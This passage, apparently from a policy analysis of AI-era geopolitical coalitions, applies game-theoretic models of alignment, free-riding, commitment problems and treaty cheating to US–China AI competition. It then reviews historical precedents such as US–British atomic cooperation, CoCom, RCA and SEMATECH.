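| China–Europe | 6 | −1 | −6 |
| China–Gulf | 3 | +1 | +3 |
| Europe–Gulf | 2 | 0 | 0 |

There are eight possible line-ups.

| One bloc | Other bloc | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| China | US, Europe, Gulf | −27 |
| China, Gulf | US, Europe | −26 |
| China, Europe | US, Gulf | −13 |
| US | China, Europe, Gulf | −12 |
| All four | None | 0 |
| Europe | US, China, Gulf | +2 |
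| Gulf | US, China, Europe | +7 |
| US, China | Europe, Gulf | +9 |

The line-up with China alone has the lowest score, −27. It is also the only valley, because from each of the other seven line-ups some player can lower the score by switching. The Gulf states get on equally well with both leaders and join the US because it is larger. That choice is fragile, because they would switch to China's side if the US–Gulf propensity fell from 1 to below 0.75. At 0.7, for example, separating the US and the Gulf states adds only 2.8 to the score, and the line-up with the Gulf states on China's side scores −27.2.

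Europe's choice is much firmer than that of the Gulf states. Europe would join China only if its propensity to work with the US fell from +1 to below −0.75. An analyst could therefore rely on the forecast for Europe unless relations with Washington collapsed, but should write scenarios for the Gulf states joining either side.

### Where the propensities come from

Nobody can measure the difference between a propensity of 1 and one of 0.7, so whoever sets the numbers can decide, perhaps unintentionally, which side the forecast puts the Gulf states on. As a safeguard, several people could set the numbers separately, using a written rule, before anyone calculates a score. If they disagree about whether the US–Gulf propensity is above or below 0.75, the forecast for the Gulf states is no better than chance.

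Hindsight is harder to remove from the historical tests. Axelrod and Bennett gave their five factors equal weight, so they could not adjust the weights to fit the known outcome. But they chose those factors, and the division into two blocs, knowing how the war had gone. A fairer test for AI coalitions would be to publish propensities now and compare the predicted line-up with what states do over the next few years.

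The mathematics is also disputed. Galam (1998), in *Comment on 'A Landscape Theory of Aggregation'*, argued that most of the results claimed for the model don't follow from it, and offered a different model from statistical physics. The published *Response to Galam's Comment* defends landscape theory by pointing to its record, including the 17 European states, but a good record doesn't settle whether the general claims follow from the equations. The dispute hardly matters with four or five players, because an analyst can list every line-up and check which ones are stable.

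### When AI changes the sizes

Landscape theory treats sizes and propensities as fixed, but rapid AI progress could change both. If every player's size doubles, all the scores quadruple and their order stays the same, so only relative growth matters. Suppose size stands for AI capability, which doubles every 12 months in the US and every 8 months in China. China overtakes the US after about ten months, and the Gulf states then do better on China's side, even though nobody's attitude has changed. If the Gulf states are signing a contract for a data centre that will take two years to build, they should care more about the sizes expected when it is finished than about today's.

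Growth may also change the propensities, but the rival accounts of alignment disagree about how. If the US grows from 4 to 8 while the others stay the same size and attitudes don't change, the Gulf states side with the US more firmly than before, and would stay even if their propensity to work with it dropped to 0.4. Schweller would expect ambitious states' propensity towards the US to rise as it grows. Waltz would expect everyone's to fall, and Walt would expect a fall only if the US also seemed more dangerous. It also takes less hostility for a larger US to lose a partner. With the US at 8, Europe joins China once its propensity towards the US drops below −0.375, compared with −0.75 when the US is at 4.

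The two-bloc format doesn't allow for hedging. *Saudi Arabia and the UAE* (Dannreuther, 2023) discusses the two Gulf states in terms of bandwagoning, balancing and hedging together, which suggests that a single choice of side is too crude for them. Placing them halfway between the blocs doesn't help, because the score becomes −26.5, exactly midway between the scores for the two sides, so the halfway position can never have the lowest score.

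Uncertainty can make waiting worthwhile, much as Tran argues. Suppose the Gulf states think their propensity towards the US is equally likely to end up at 1 or 0.5. If they commit to the US now, they lose their tie with China, a discomfort of 3. If they commit to China, they lose their tie with the US, a discomfort of either 4 or 2, which averages 3. If they wait until they know, they can choose the US in the first case and China in the second, for an average discomfort of 2.5. Waiting reduces their average discomfort by 0.5, so they should hedge as long as the delay itself adds less than that. Fast AI progress could make delay more harmful, for instance if the leaders give scarce chips to whoever commits first.

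## Testing whether a coalition would hold

A player can join the side that suits it best and still leave a year later. It may get a better offer from someone else, which the core already covers. A coalition can also fail because its benefits reach those who do no work for it, because one member expects to be much weaker later, because someone cheats in secret, or because a partner's quarrels become too dangerous to share. An analyst should check for each of these separately, since any one can break a coalition.

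### Free-riding

If several AI companies slow down so that safety research can catch up, a company that keeps racing also benefits from the added safety. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies the same problem in treaties on shared resources such as the climate. No outside authority can force a country to join such a treaty or stay in it, so the treaty has to make membership worthwhile.

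A coalition is *internally stable* if no member would gain by leaving, and *externally stable* if no outsider would gain by joining. *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection* (Osmani and Tol, 2006) traces this idea to a 1983 study of cartels by d'Aspremont and colleagues. A firm outside a cartel can sell at the high price the members maintain without having to limit its own sales.

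Suppose n actors each choose an effort, q, towards a shared goal. Effort costs an actor ½q², so each extra unit costs more than the last, and every unit that anyone contributes benefits each actor by b. An actor outside the coalition considers only its own benefit and chooses q = b. The k members of the coalition consider the benefit to all of them, so each chooses q = kb. The limit on membership follows in four steps:

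1. After paying for its own effort, a member gets b²(½k² − k + n).
2. If it leaves, the other members reduce their effort to (k − 1)b each, and the leaver gets b²(k² − 3k + n + 1½).
3. Staying is at least as good as leaving when k² − 4k + 3 is at most 0.
4. That expression equals (k − 1)(k − 3), so the coalition can have at most three members.

The table shows the result for ten actors with b = 1.

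| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Each of the ten actors would get 50 in a full coalition, compared with 9.5 if there were no coalition. But any one of them could get 81.5 by leaving the full coalition, because the other nine would still be working hard. A coalition of three is also externally stable, since an outsider who joined as the fourth member would drop from 15.5 to 14.

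Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, finds the same limit of three members in a climate model and points out that the limit doesn't depend on the size of the benefit. If the model applies to AI, leaders who become more worried about it would work harder, but their coalition wouldn't grow. Real agreements are often much larger. The Paris Agreement on climate has 195 signatories, but each sets its own target and the targets aren't legally binding. A large AI coalition is therefore plausible if it asks little of its members, but it would need something extra to hold it together if it asked for more.

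A coalition can reserve some benefits for its members to help it hold. In the example, a coalition of four holds if each member gets an extra 1.5 from membership. Each member needs an extra 4 in a coalition of five and an extra 31.5 in a coalition of ten. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions on states that stay out.

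Penalties become stronger as a coalition grows, because more members impose them. If each member imposes a trade penalty of 1 on every outsider, the coalition can have five members. If the penalty is 3.5, it can have all ten. These figures leave out what the penalties cost the members. For example, a member that buys its chipmaking tools from a departing member may refuse to penalize it.

With an entry threshold, an agreement takes effect only once enough actors have joined. If all ten must join, a member that leaves ends the agreement and gets 9.5 instead of 81.5, so it stays. But the other nine would each get 41.5 by continuing without it and only 9.5 by giving up, so they have reason to abandon the threshold. A member that expects them to do so may leave anyway. Thresholds are more credible when the goal cannot be achieved without everyone.

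The limit of three also assumes that a member that leaves expects everyone else to stay. Harstad describes models in which members can leave but not return, and each considers who would leave next. In a coalition of five, a member expects that if it left, another would follow, because a coalition of four is unstable. It gets 17.5 by staying and would get 15.5 outside the remaining coalition of three, so it stays. The stable sizes become 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20, so the largest stable coalition among ten actors has eight members.

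Several small coalitions can also exist at once. In the example, three groups of three, with one actor alone, produce a total effort of 28, compared with 16 for a single group of three and 100 for a coalition of all ten. Separate safety agreements, one among American companies, one among Chinese companies and one among middle powers, might therefore achieve more than a single small agreement would, but far less than a global one.

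Adding up members' efforts is less useful for judging a halt to AI development, because the result depends on the fastest developer outside the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimated that a joint US–Chinese pause might last a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. The analyst should therefore identify the closest outside competitor and estimate how far behind it is. Free-riding often begins before anyone formally leaves, when members ask for exemptions or reduce their effort to what they would have done anyway.

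### When one side is losing strength

A coalition can break down even if every member does its share and can see what the others are doing. In a *commitment problem*, a bargain fails because both sides know that one will later be strong enough to break its promise. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) used this to explain why states fight wars that leave both worse off than a deal would have. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the same mechanism appears in models of coups, civil wars and disputes between political parties. In an AI scenario, "fighting" can mean any damaging use of strength before that strength fades, such as cutting off a partner's chips or taking over a lab.

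Suppose two sides divide one unit of gains in each period. The side that is losing strength would get p − c per period by fighting now, where p is the share it expects to win and c is the amount that fighting takes away from that share. If it waits, its expected share falls to p′, and fighting would bring only p′ − c. Both sides value a gain in the next period at δ times the same gain now.

Fighting now is worth (p − c)/(1 − δ) in total. If the weakening side keeps the peace, the most it can get in this period is the whole unit. From then on, the rising side will offer it no more than it could get by fighting, p′ − c. Peace therefore fails when

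(p − c)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(p′ − c)/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9, c = 0.1 and p = 0.5, fighting now is worth 4 to the weakening side. If p′ is 0.45, peace can be worth up to 4.15, and the rising side can secure it by giving up 85% of the first period's gains. If p′ is 0.4, peace is worth 3.7 at most. To prevent war, the rising side would have to hand over 1.3 units in the first period, but only 1 unit exists. It could promise to hand over the rest later, but by then it would have no reason to keep its word. Fearon stresses that the weakening side fights because it expects to have to accept a worse peace, not because it expects an attack.

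This result depends on who makes the offers. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes them and takes all it can. In Powell's version, the weakening side makes them, so it keeps what both sides save by not fighting. In that version, if each side loses 0.1 by fighting, peace becomes impossible only when p′ falls below about 0.23. A fall to 0.2 is therefore dangerous whoever makes the offers, but a fall to 0.4 is dangerous mainly when the rising side makes them.

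Fast AI progress makes large shifts more likely because capabilities change more in each period. Suppose each side's share equals its share of their combined AI capability, and a period is one year. Two states start with equal capability, but one doubles its capability every 12 months and the other every 8 months. After a year, the slower state's share has fallen from 0.5 to 0.41, and peace fails under Fearon's condition. If both grew at half those rates, its share would be 0.46 after a year, and peace could hold.

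In the extreme case, a state would gain a decisive strategic advantage and no treaty could restrain it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a more than 50% chance that a state would gain such an advantage by developing superintelligence alone. In the example, peace is worth at most 1 to a rival that expects to get nothing afterwards, so the rival fights now if its current share is above 0.2. Weaker states have less reason to fight, which fits Walt's account of bandwagoning.

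There isn't much history to test this on, because large and rapid economic shifts between states are exceedingly rare, according to *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018). Monteiro and Debs have also argued that the commitment problem can't explain preventive war by itself, according to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* in Political Violence at a Glance. If a rival can see a weapons programme and would attack to stop it, a state has good reason not to start one. War becomes possible when the rival can't tell whether the programme exists, as with Iraq in 2003, which turned out to have no nuclear programme. On this view, an openly announced AI project is less likely to cause a war than a suspected secret one.

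The rising side can make its promises more believable by sharing access to its models early. If this keeps a partner's p′ at 0.45 instead of 0.4, peace becomes possible again, so the rising side may gain by giving up part of its lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes protected chips on which a partner could run a model privately. The partner couldn't extract the weights, and the owner couldn't withdraw access. A sharing deal would also have to cover future models, because access to an old model is worth little if its successor is much better.

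Some concessions meant to satisfy a demand make the recipient stronger and able to demand more. Powell finds that two sides can avoid fighting if each concession shifts power only slightly, but a large shift can make a deal impossible. Chips can be sold in small batches, whereas handing over a model's weights is a single large step that nobody can reverse.

A *hostage* is something valuable that a side would lose by breaking its promise, such as a data centre in its partner's territory. When p′ falls to 0.4, a hostage makes peace possible if it is valuable enough to keep the rising side transferring an extra 0.034 per period. Aarne and Petrie suggest a mutual version, in which each bloc could disable many of the other's AI chips by withholding the licences they need to operate. Hostages lose value over time, so a data centre full of old chips wouldn't restrain a state that had since built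 ten better data centres.

Technical limits can bind the rising side more directly. Aarne and Petrie propose adding to each AI chip a secure processor that could block computations that break agreed rules. Changing the rules would require digital signatures from all or most of the participating states, so no state could change them alone, however strong it became. A state that could make its own chips could still leave gradually, but the others would have time to react. The rules are also hard to write, because a chip often can't detect whether someone will use its results to cause harm.

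When a commitment problem is developing, the side that expects to weaken usually wants its benefits immediately and puts little value on promises about later years. A government that suddenly demands board seats or a copy of the weights, instead of a long contract, may expect its bargaining position to worsen soon.

### Cheating in secret

When a member leaves a coalition openly, its partners respond by reducing their effort, but a member that cheats in secret keeps benefiting from their full effort until they find out. In *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, McEvoy and Stranlund (2006) therefore call the term "self-enforcing" misleading, because most studies that use it test whether members would stay but not whether they would comply.

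Harstad gives a condition for compliance when partners catch a cheat only some of the time and then suspend cooperation. If δ is 0.9 and each member contributes the amount that is best for the coalition, an 11% chance of detection per period is enough to deter cheating when the suspension is permanent. The required chance rises to 27% for a five-period suspension and 58% for a two-period one. A one-period suspension is too short to deter cheating even if detection is certain. Partners likely to forgive each other quickly therefore need much better inspections.

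Retaliation also requires the victim to survive. Fearon illustrates the case where the victim wouldn't survive with two gunslingers. Both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. If secret AI work could produce a decisive strategic advantage, the threat to end cooperation later would fail for the same reason.

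Aarne and Petrie model the temptation to cheat in an agreement between two blocs. Cooperation is worth 1 to each. If one defects, the other follows once it finds out, and the two race. Winning the race is worth U and losing it is worth 0. The race ends in a catastrophe, also worth 0 to both, with probability D. If there is no catastrophe, the first to defect wins with probability W. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

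U × (1 − D) × W < 1.

Aarne and Petrie set U at 1.5 and D at 0.1. They base D partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. With these values, the agreement is stable if a secret defector's chance of winning is below 0.74. They think inspections could detect cheating early enough to keep the chance below that level.

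The conclusion is sensitive to how much each side wants to win. If U is 2, the limit on W falls to 0.56, so even a small head start could make cheating worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe makes the agreement look safer than it is, because a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than to AI. If defeat is given a value of 0.3, the original limit on W falls from 0.74 to 0.68. They also say that cooperation is stable for any W once D exceeds 1/U, but under their own inequality the threshold is 1 − 1/U. If U is 5, the risk of catastrophe must therefore be above 80%, not 20%, for cooperation to be stable for any W.

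A state that is already ahead may not want to join. If it expects to win a race with 80% probability and U is 1.5, it prefers the agreement only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. The other side could offer concessions to make cooperation worth more to the leader. If the leader put the risk at 10%, it would join if cooperation were worth more than 1.08.

To estimate W, a scenario writer needs to work out how far a cheat could get before being detected. Parrack's figures, in which 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, give a rough starting point. If that relation holds at smaller scales, a secret project with a tenth of a leading lab's compute would work at about 31% of the lab's speed and make nearly four months of normal progress in a year. That would raise its capability by about 24% if capability normally doubles every year, but would more than double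 it if the normal doubling time is three months. An inspection system that is good enough in a slow scenario could therefore be useless if progress is fast.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored sites. At typical efficiency, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach the agreement's training limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a cheater would have to hide a much larger cluster or many small ones. A government could also falsely report some of its chips missing and move them to a secret site. Aarne and Petrie suggest denying operating licences to missing chips.

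Random tests work better against large-scale cheating than against theft. If inspectors test one in every 1,000 new chips, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered chip when 1,000 have been altered, but less than a 10% chance when 100 have. Training a forbidden model would take many altered chips, whereas stealing the weights of an existing model might take only one.

Aarne and Petrie expect agreements based on inspections alone to be more stable in most cases than agreements enforced by rules built into the chips, provided that a few hours of cheating can't be decisive. With inspections, the victim can start racing as soon as it discovers the cheating. But a party that gets around built-in rules can race while its partner's chips are still restricted, and it could refuse to sign any change that would release them. The drawback of inspections is that if the agreement collapses,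 both sides have large stocks of unrestricted chips ready for a race.

Refused inspections and unexplained chip losses are signs of trouble, although an honest state might also refuse inspections or leave losses unexplained to protect military secrets. Partners can recover from a small violation if it hasn't given the violator a large lead. The violator would probably have to accept more intrusive inspections for a while, because a member that hid one data centre may have hidden others.

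### Abandonment and entrapment

Members that keep their promises can still disagree about how far those promises go. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes members' opposite fears of *abandonment*, where a partner fails to help when needed, and *entrapment*, where a partner drags them into a conflict over interests they don't share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A firm promise reassures an ally but may encourage it to take risks, while a vague promise keeps it cautious but may lead it to seek another partner.

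Snyder notes that a vague promise gives a state more influence over its ally, but a firm one is better at deterring their common opponent. The state can't easily be vague with its ally and firm with the opponent, because each may hear what it told the other.

In an invented example, the US is deciding whether to promise to retaliate for any cyberattack on a partner's data centres. With a firm promise, there is a 5% chance that the partner abandons the US and a 20% chance that it drags the US into a conflict. With a vague promise, the chances are 20% and 5%. If the US would lose 100 from abandonment and 60 from the conflict, its expected loss is 17 with the firm promise and 23 with the vague one. If AI weapons raise the loss from the conflict to 150, the expected losses become 35 and 27.5, and the vague promise is better. The US might therefore weaken its commitment even though it values the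 partner as much as before.

A state can value a partner without needing its help. Snyder distinguishes direct dependence on a partner's help from an indirect interest in keeping that partner out of a rival's hands. During the Cold War, the US didn't need European armies to defend its territory, but it had a strong interest in containing Soviet power. Likewise, it might not need a middle power's data centres but still pay a lot to keep China from using them.

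Snyder argues that the dilemma is milder when two great powers dominate, because their allies have few alternatives, which makes abandonment less likely. The US and China lead in AI, but some states can still move between their camps, as Kazakhstan's membership in both shows. Abandonment is therefore a more serious risk in loose AI groups than in a Cold War alliance, while entrapment is more likely where partners have promised military help.

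Leppo's study of two-member defensive alliances since the Second World War found that deeper agreements went with a higher likelihood of conflict. Deep commitments may encourage allies to take risks, or states may make them because they already expect trouble, and the correlation alone can't show which. Rubin argues that a state may justifiably break a promise to defend its ally if it has good reason to think that entrapment is likely and imminent and it can't reduce the danger in another way. A government that wanted to stay out of a war could use that argument, so a defence promise is probably least reliable when the ally seems to have caused the crisis.

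The same trade-off exists between companies and governments. A lab that relies on defence contracts could lose them after an election, or a foreign state could treat its data centres as military targets. If the lab fears abandonment, it will probably ask for longer contracts and a guaranteed power supply. If it fears entrapment, it will want a say in how the government uses its models, or the right to withdraw them. Hostages and built-in limits can worsen the fear of entrapment, because a partner that can't leave can't restrain the other side by threatening to.

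## What past alliances show

A coalition that looks stable on paper can still break, so it helps to know how often real partners have kept their commitments. The best counts are for military alliances, because it is fairly clear which allies helped in a war. The evidence on technology deals is mostly individual cases.

### How often allies keep their promises

Early statistical studies suggested that states joined their allies in war only about 25% of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) looked at what the treaties required and found that states kept their commitments 74.5% of the time. Many treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and some don't require anyone to fight, so a state can stay out of an ally's war without breaking a promise.

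Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, explains how researchers count kept and broken alliance promises. They start with a list of wars and check which alliances' promises each war triggered. Each alliance triggered by a war is a separate test. An ally passes if it fights on its partner's side as promised, or stays neutral if it promised only that. It fails if it fights against its partner or doesn't send the help it promised.

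Leeds and colleagues covered the period from 1816 to the Second World War. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, extended the count to 2003 and found that states kept 50% of their promises, or 41% for defence alliances. Most of the drop comes from the later years. Storm counts 59 tests before 1945 and 43 afterwards, and the published percentages for defence alliances fit 36 promises kept in the earlier period (61%) and 6 in the later one (14%).

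Storm argues that the later figure makes allies look less reliable than they are. An alliance counts as tested only in a war between states with at least 500 battle deaths within a year, and such wars have become less common. Only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 were tested, compared with 53% in the earlier period. The count leaves out the attacks of 11 September 2001 because the attacker wasn't a state, although they led NATO to invoke its mutual defence clause for the only time. It also treats an ally as absent unless it contributes at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 soldiers, so weapons deliveries aren't counted.

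By this measure, the US has kept none of its alliance promises since 1945, but Storm finds only five relevant tests. Two were crises in the Taiwan Strait in the 1950s, one was the Bangladesh war of 1971, and two came from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The US had promised to defend both countries, so it couldn't have fought for either without breaking its word to the other. Most of its two-party defence treaties since 1945 also require only that each side "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", which isn't clearly a promise to send troops.

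Attackers may also avoid the most reliable alliances. Suppose that members of 80 alliances would keep their promises 90% of the time, and members of 20 others only 20% of the time. The average across all 100 is 76%. If attackers test four of the reliable alliances and ten of the unreliable ones, researchers will find that allies keep their promises only about 40% of the time.

In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) use updated data and several coding rules to estimate that members fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked in wars over two centuries. They too find that alliances were less reliable after 1945, especially those with many members, but a few closely related cases account for the low figure for alliances with many members.

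| Study | Period | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816 to the Second World War | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all types | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence only | 1816–2003 | 41% |
| Chiba and colleagues | Two centuries | About two-thirds |

A two-thirds chance of being honoured is a reasonable starting point for a defence treaty in a scenario, but some promises deserve less trust. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states were more likely to break a promise if their power or policymaking process had changed since they signed. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to break promises. Rapid AI progress would shift power quickly, and the US and China are both major powers, so in a fast scenario the chance of either keeping a promise is probably closer to one-half.

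### US–British atomic cooperation, 1943–1958

AI partners would often be promising to share technology, whereas military allies promise help in a war. The closest precedent is British and American work on the atomic bomb. In 1941 British research was ahead, and Britain was slow to take up an American offer of a joint project. A year later the Americans were ahead. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset". American officials decided they no longer needed British help and stopped sharing most information. Britain estimated that a project of its own would take 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and would probably finish too late to affect the war in Europe. By 1943 the Americans wanted a few British scientists back to help with bomb design.

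In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use the atomic bomb against anyone else, or pass on information about it, without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same problems would share their findings fully, but sharing information about large plants would require special arrangements. Britain agreed to accept whatever post-war commercial rights the US president considered fair.

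In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill also promised that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both agreed to end it. After Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of this promise, so the secretary of war had to ask the British for one. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the British copy with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

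The partners soon disagreed about what they had promised. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes the dispute. In November 1945 Truman, British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". Attlee thought this entitled Britain to help with its own atomic plants. Truman replied that the statement covered only basic science. American officials also worried about plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

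Congress then restricted the release of atomic information, even to allies, through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, or McMahon Act. It passed the act without having been told about the Quebec Agreement. Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper learned of the agreement later and were alarmed that Britain could veto American use of the bomb. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Forrestal recorded a meeting with the two senators about the atomic agreements and their relation to Marshall Plan aid, which Britain badly needed. In *Mr. Lovett's remarks to JCCAE*, Lovett assured the congressional atomic committee that its members now knew the American position, "as was not formerly the case".

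Britain still had uranium to bargain with. Since July 1946 it had split new ore equally with the United States, so stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. Under an arrangement made in January 1948, Britain gave up its veto and let the US have most of the ore. In return it got information in nine areas, but less than it wanted, because the McMahon Act still limited what American officials could share.

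Senator McMahon reportedly told Churchill later that the Act would not have passed if Congress had known about the agreement. But the other senators' reaction suggests that Congress might instead have demanded an end to the veto sooner.

A personal promise lasted even less time. On 7 December 1950, Truman told Attlee that he wouldn't consider using the atomic bomb without consulting Britain (Jessup, 1950, *Memorandum for the Record*). Truman refused to put this in writing, saying that a man's word "wasn't made any better by writing it down". The next day's joint statement mentioned only his desire to keep Attlee informed. American officials later asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they gave Washington but kept it in their own.

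Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. Congress loosened the law the following year, and in July 1958 the two governments signed a broad agreement to cooperate on nuclear weapons, which is still in force. By then Britain had working designs to offer and needed American help less, so it could get better terms. The Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite in October 1957 probably also contributed to the agreement, because it made Washington keener to pool scientific work with its allies.

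### The wartime alliance with the Soviet Union

The US, Britain and the Soviet Union allied in 1941 because each needed the others to defeat Germany. The Soviet army did most of the land fighting in Europe, and the US sent it roughly $11 billion worth of trucks, food, aircraft and other supplies. Britain and the Soviet Union signed a twenty-year alliance in 1942. Moscow didn't formally cancel it until 1955, years after the two had become adversaries, so the length of a treaty can be a poor measure of how long a coalition lasts.

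The wartime alliance with the Soviet Union did not extend to the atomic bomb. Churchill wanted an Anglo-American monopoly on it that would also keep the peace after the war, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office. In 1944 he and Roosevelt agreed to reject a suggestion to tell the world about the project and seek international control, but Soviet spies found out about the project anyway.

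In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous atomic activities everywhere and inspect the rest. No state could veto punishment for violations. The US would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first and add controls later.

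In December 1946, the United Nations' atomic commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet delegate had not taken part in discussing the draft (United Nations, 1946). The report's plan was useless without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Each proposal asked one side to give up its main advantage before the other did, which created a commitment problem. A different offer might still have failed, because Stalin had already ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945. An AI leader that offers to share control only after its rivals stop work would probably be refused too.

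### CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in 1950. The US, its West European allies and later Japan drew up lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty, so each government enforced the lists through its own laws. Any member could veto an exception.

The US needed its allies' cooperation because the Soviet Union could otherwise buy similar goods from them. The allies wanted trade with the East, but they also wanted American protection and aid. In 1951 Congress threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. The threat weakened as Europe recovered. In 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions on trade with China, despite American objections.

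Companies committed the best-known breach. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sent the Soviet Union four advanced milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The sellers got export approval by describing the machines as simpler models.

The scheme came to light only because an employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in late 1985, about three years after the first shipment. Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial. American officials later said the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to detect, but the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

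In 1987 Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. Japan tightened its export law, and the US barred Toshiba Machine's products for three years. CoCom survived the scandal and closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia joined its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which each member decides for itself which exports to allow.

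The episode suggests that scenario writers should ask what companies gain from cheating, even if their governments want to comply. The sale brought in only about $17 million, which was tiny compared with the military value American officials claimed for it.

### The Radio Corporation of America

In 1919 General Electric was negotiating to sell the best long-distance radio transmitters of the time to the British-controlled Marconi companies. US Navy officers objected because Britain already dominated undersea telegraph cables and might now dominate radio too. The Navy had wanted the government to own the radio stations, but Congress had declined. At the Navy's urging, General Electric created the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over Marconi's American business. RCA limited foreign shareholding to 20% and let a Navy representative attend board meetings.

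General Electric needed customers to replace Marconi, and the Navy needed a company that could build a worldwide network. They also needed other companies' patents, because no company held all the rights required to make good radio equipment. By 1921 AT&T, Westinghouse and the United Fruit Company had joined them. The partners pooled roughly 2,000 patents and divided the business among themselves.

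The partners had planned mainly for messages between ships and across oceans, but within a few years the profits were in broadcasting to people's homes. AT&T fought with the others over who had the right to broadcast, and in 1926 it sold its main station to RCA and left the business.

By then British control of American radio was no longer a danger, and officials worried more about RCA's power. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case in 1930, and in 1932 General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to give up their RCA shares. The Navy had encouraged the coalition but couldn't protect it from another part of the government.

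### SEMATECH

Japanese chipmakers overtook their American rivals in world sales in the mid-1980s. A 1984 law had reduced the antitrust risks of joint research, and in 1987 fourteen US companies, including Intel and IBM, formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. The Pentagon, which feared depending on foreign chips, contributed about $100 million a year with Congress's approval, and the members matched it.

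SEMATECH's members were still competitors and didn't want to reveal their best production methods. The consortium therefore moved from developing production methods together to helping the companies that supplied chipmaking tools. Better tools helped every member without requiring any of them to share secrets. But members that had wanted more work on production methods got less for their fees. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, and Harris followed.

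American chipmakers regained the lead in the early 1990s. SEMATECH's share of the credit is uncertain, because demand for Intel's processors and a trade agreement with Japan also helped. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared members with other American chip companies and estimated that SEMATECH reduced its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year, three times the federal contribution.

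The members may have saved that money by avoiding duplicate work, so they didn't necessarily learn less. But if joint research saved them so much, they had reason to pay for it without a subsidy. They gave up federal funding after 1996, kept the consortium going and later admitted foreign companies. A government that pays for a similar AI consortium shouldn't assume that total research will increase, or that members will still need its money after a few years.

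### What made the coalitions hold

A common threat helped start all five coalitions, but it explains less well when they ended. The wartime alliance and CoCom lost their purpose when the threat disappeared. SEMATECH continued after its members had recovered from Japanese competition, because they still saved money by working together. US–British atomic cooperation broke down just as both countries were becoming more afraid of the Soviet Union.

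The terms of past alliances changed with what the partners needed from each other. Britain got a veto over the use of the atomic bomb when the Americans wanted its scientists, lost the veto when it needed American aid, and got better cooperation once it had its own hydrogen bomb. American influence over CoCom weakened as Europe needed less aid. Britain's scientists and American aid each gave leverage for only a few years.

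The coalitions were also safer when the people able to undo them had agreed to them. Congress had approved SEMATECH's funding but hadn't known about the Quebec Agreement. RCA had the Navy's support but no protection from antitrust officials. CoCom lasted 44 years without a formal treaty because the governments involved controlled their own export licences and cooperated.

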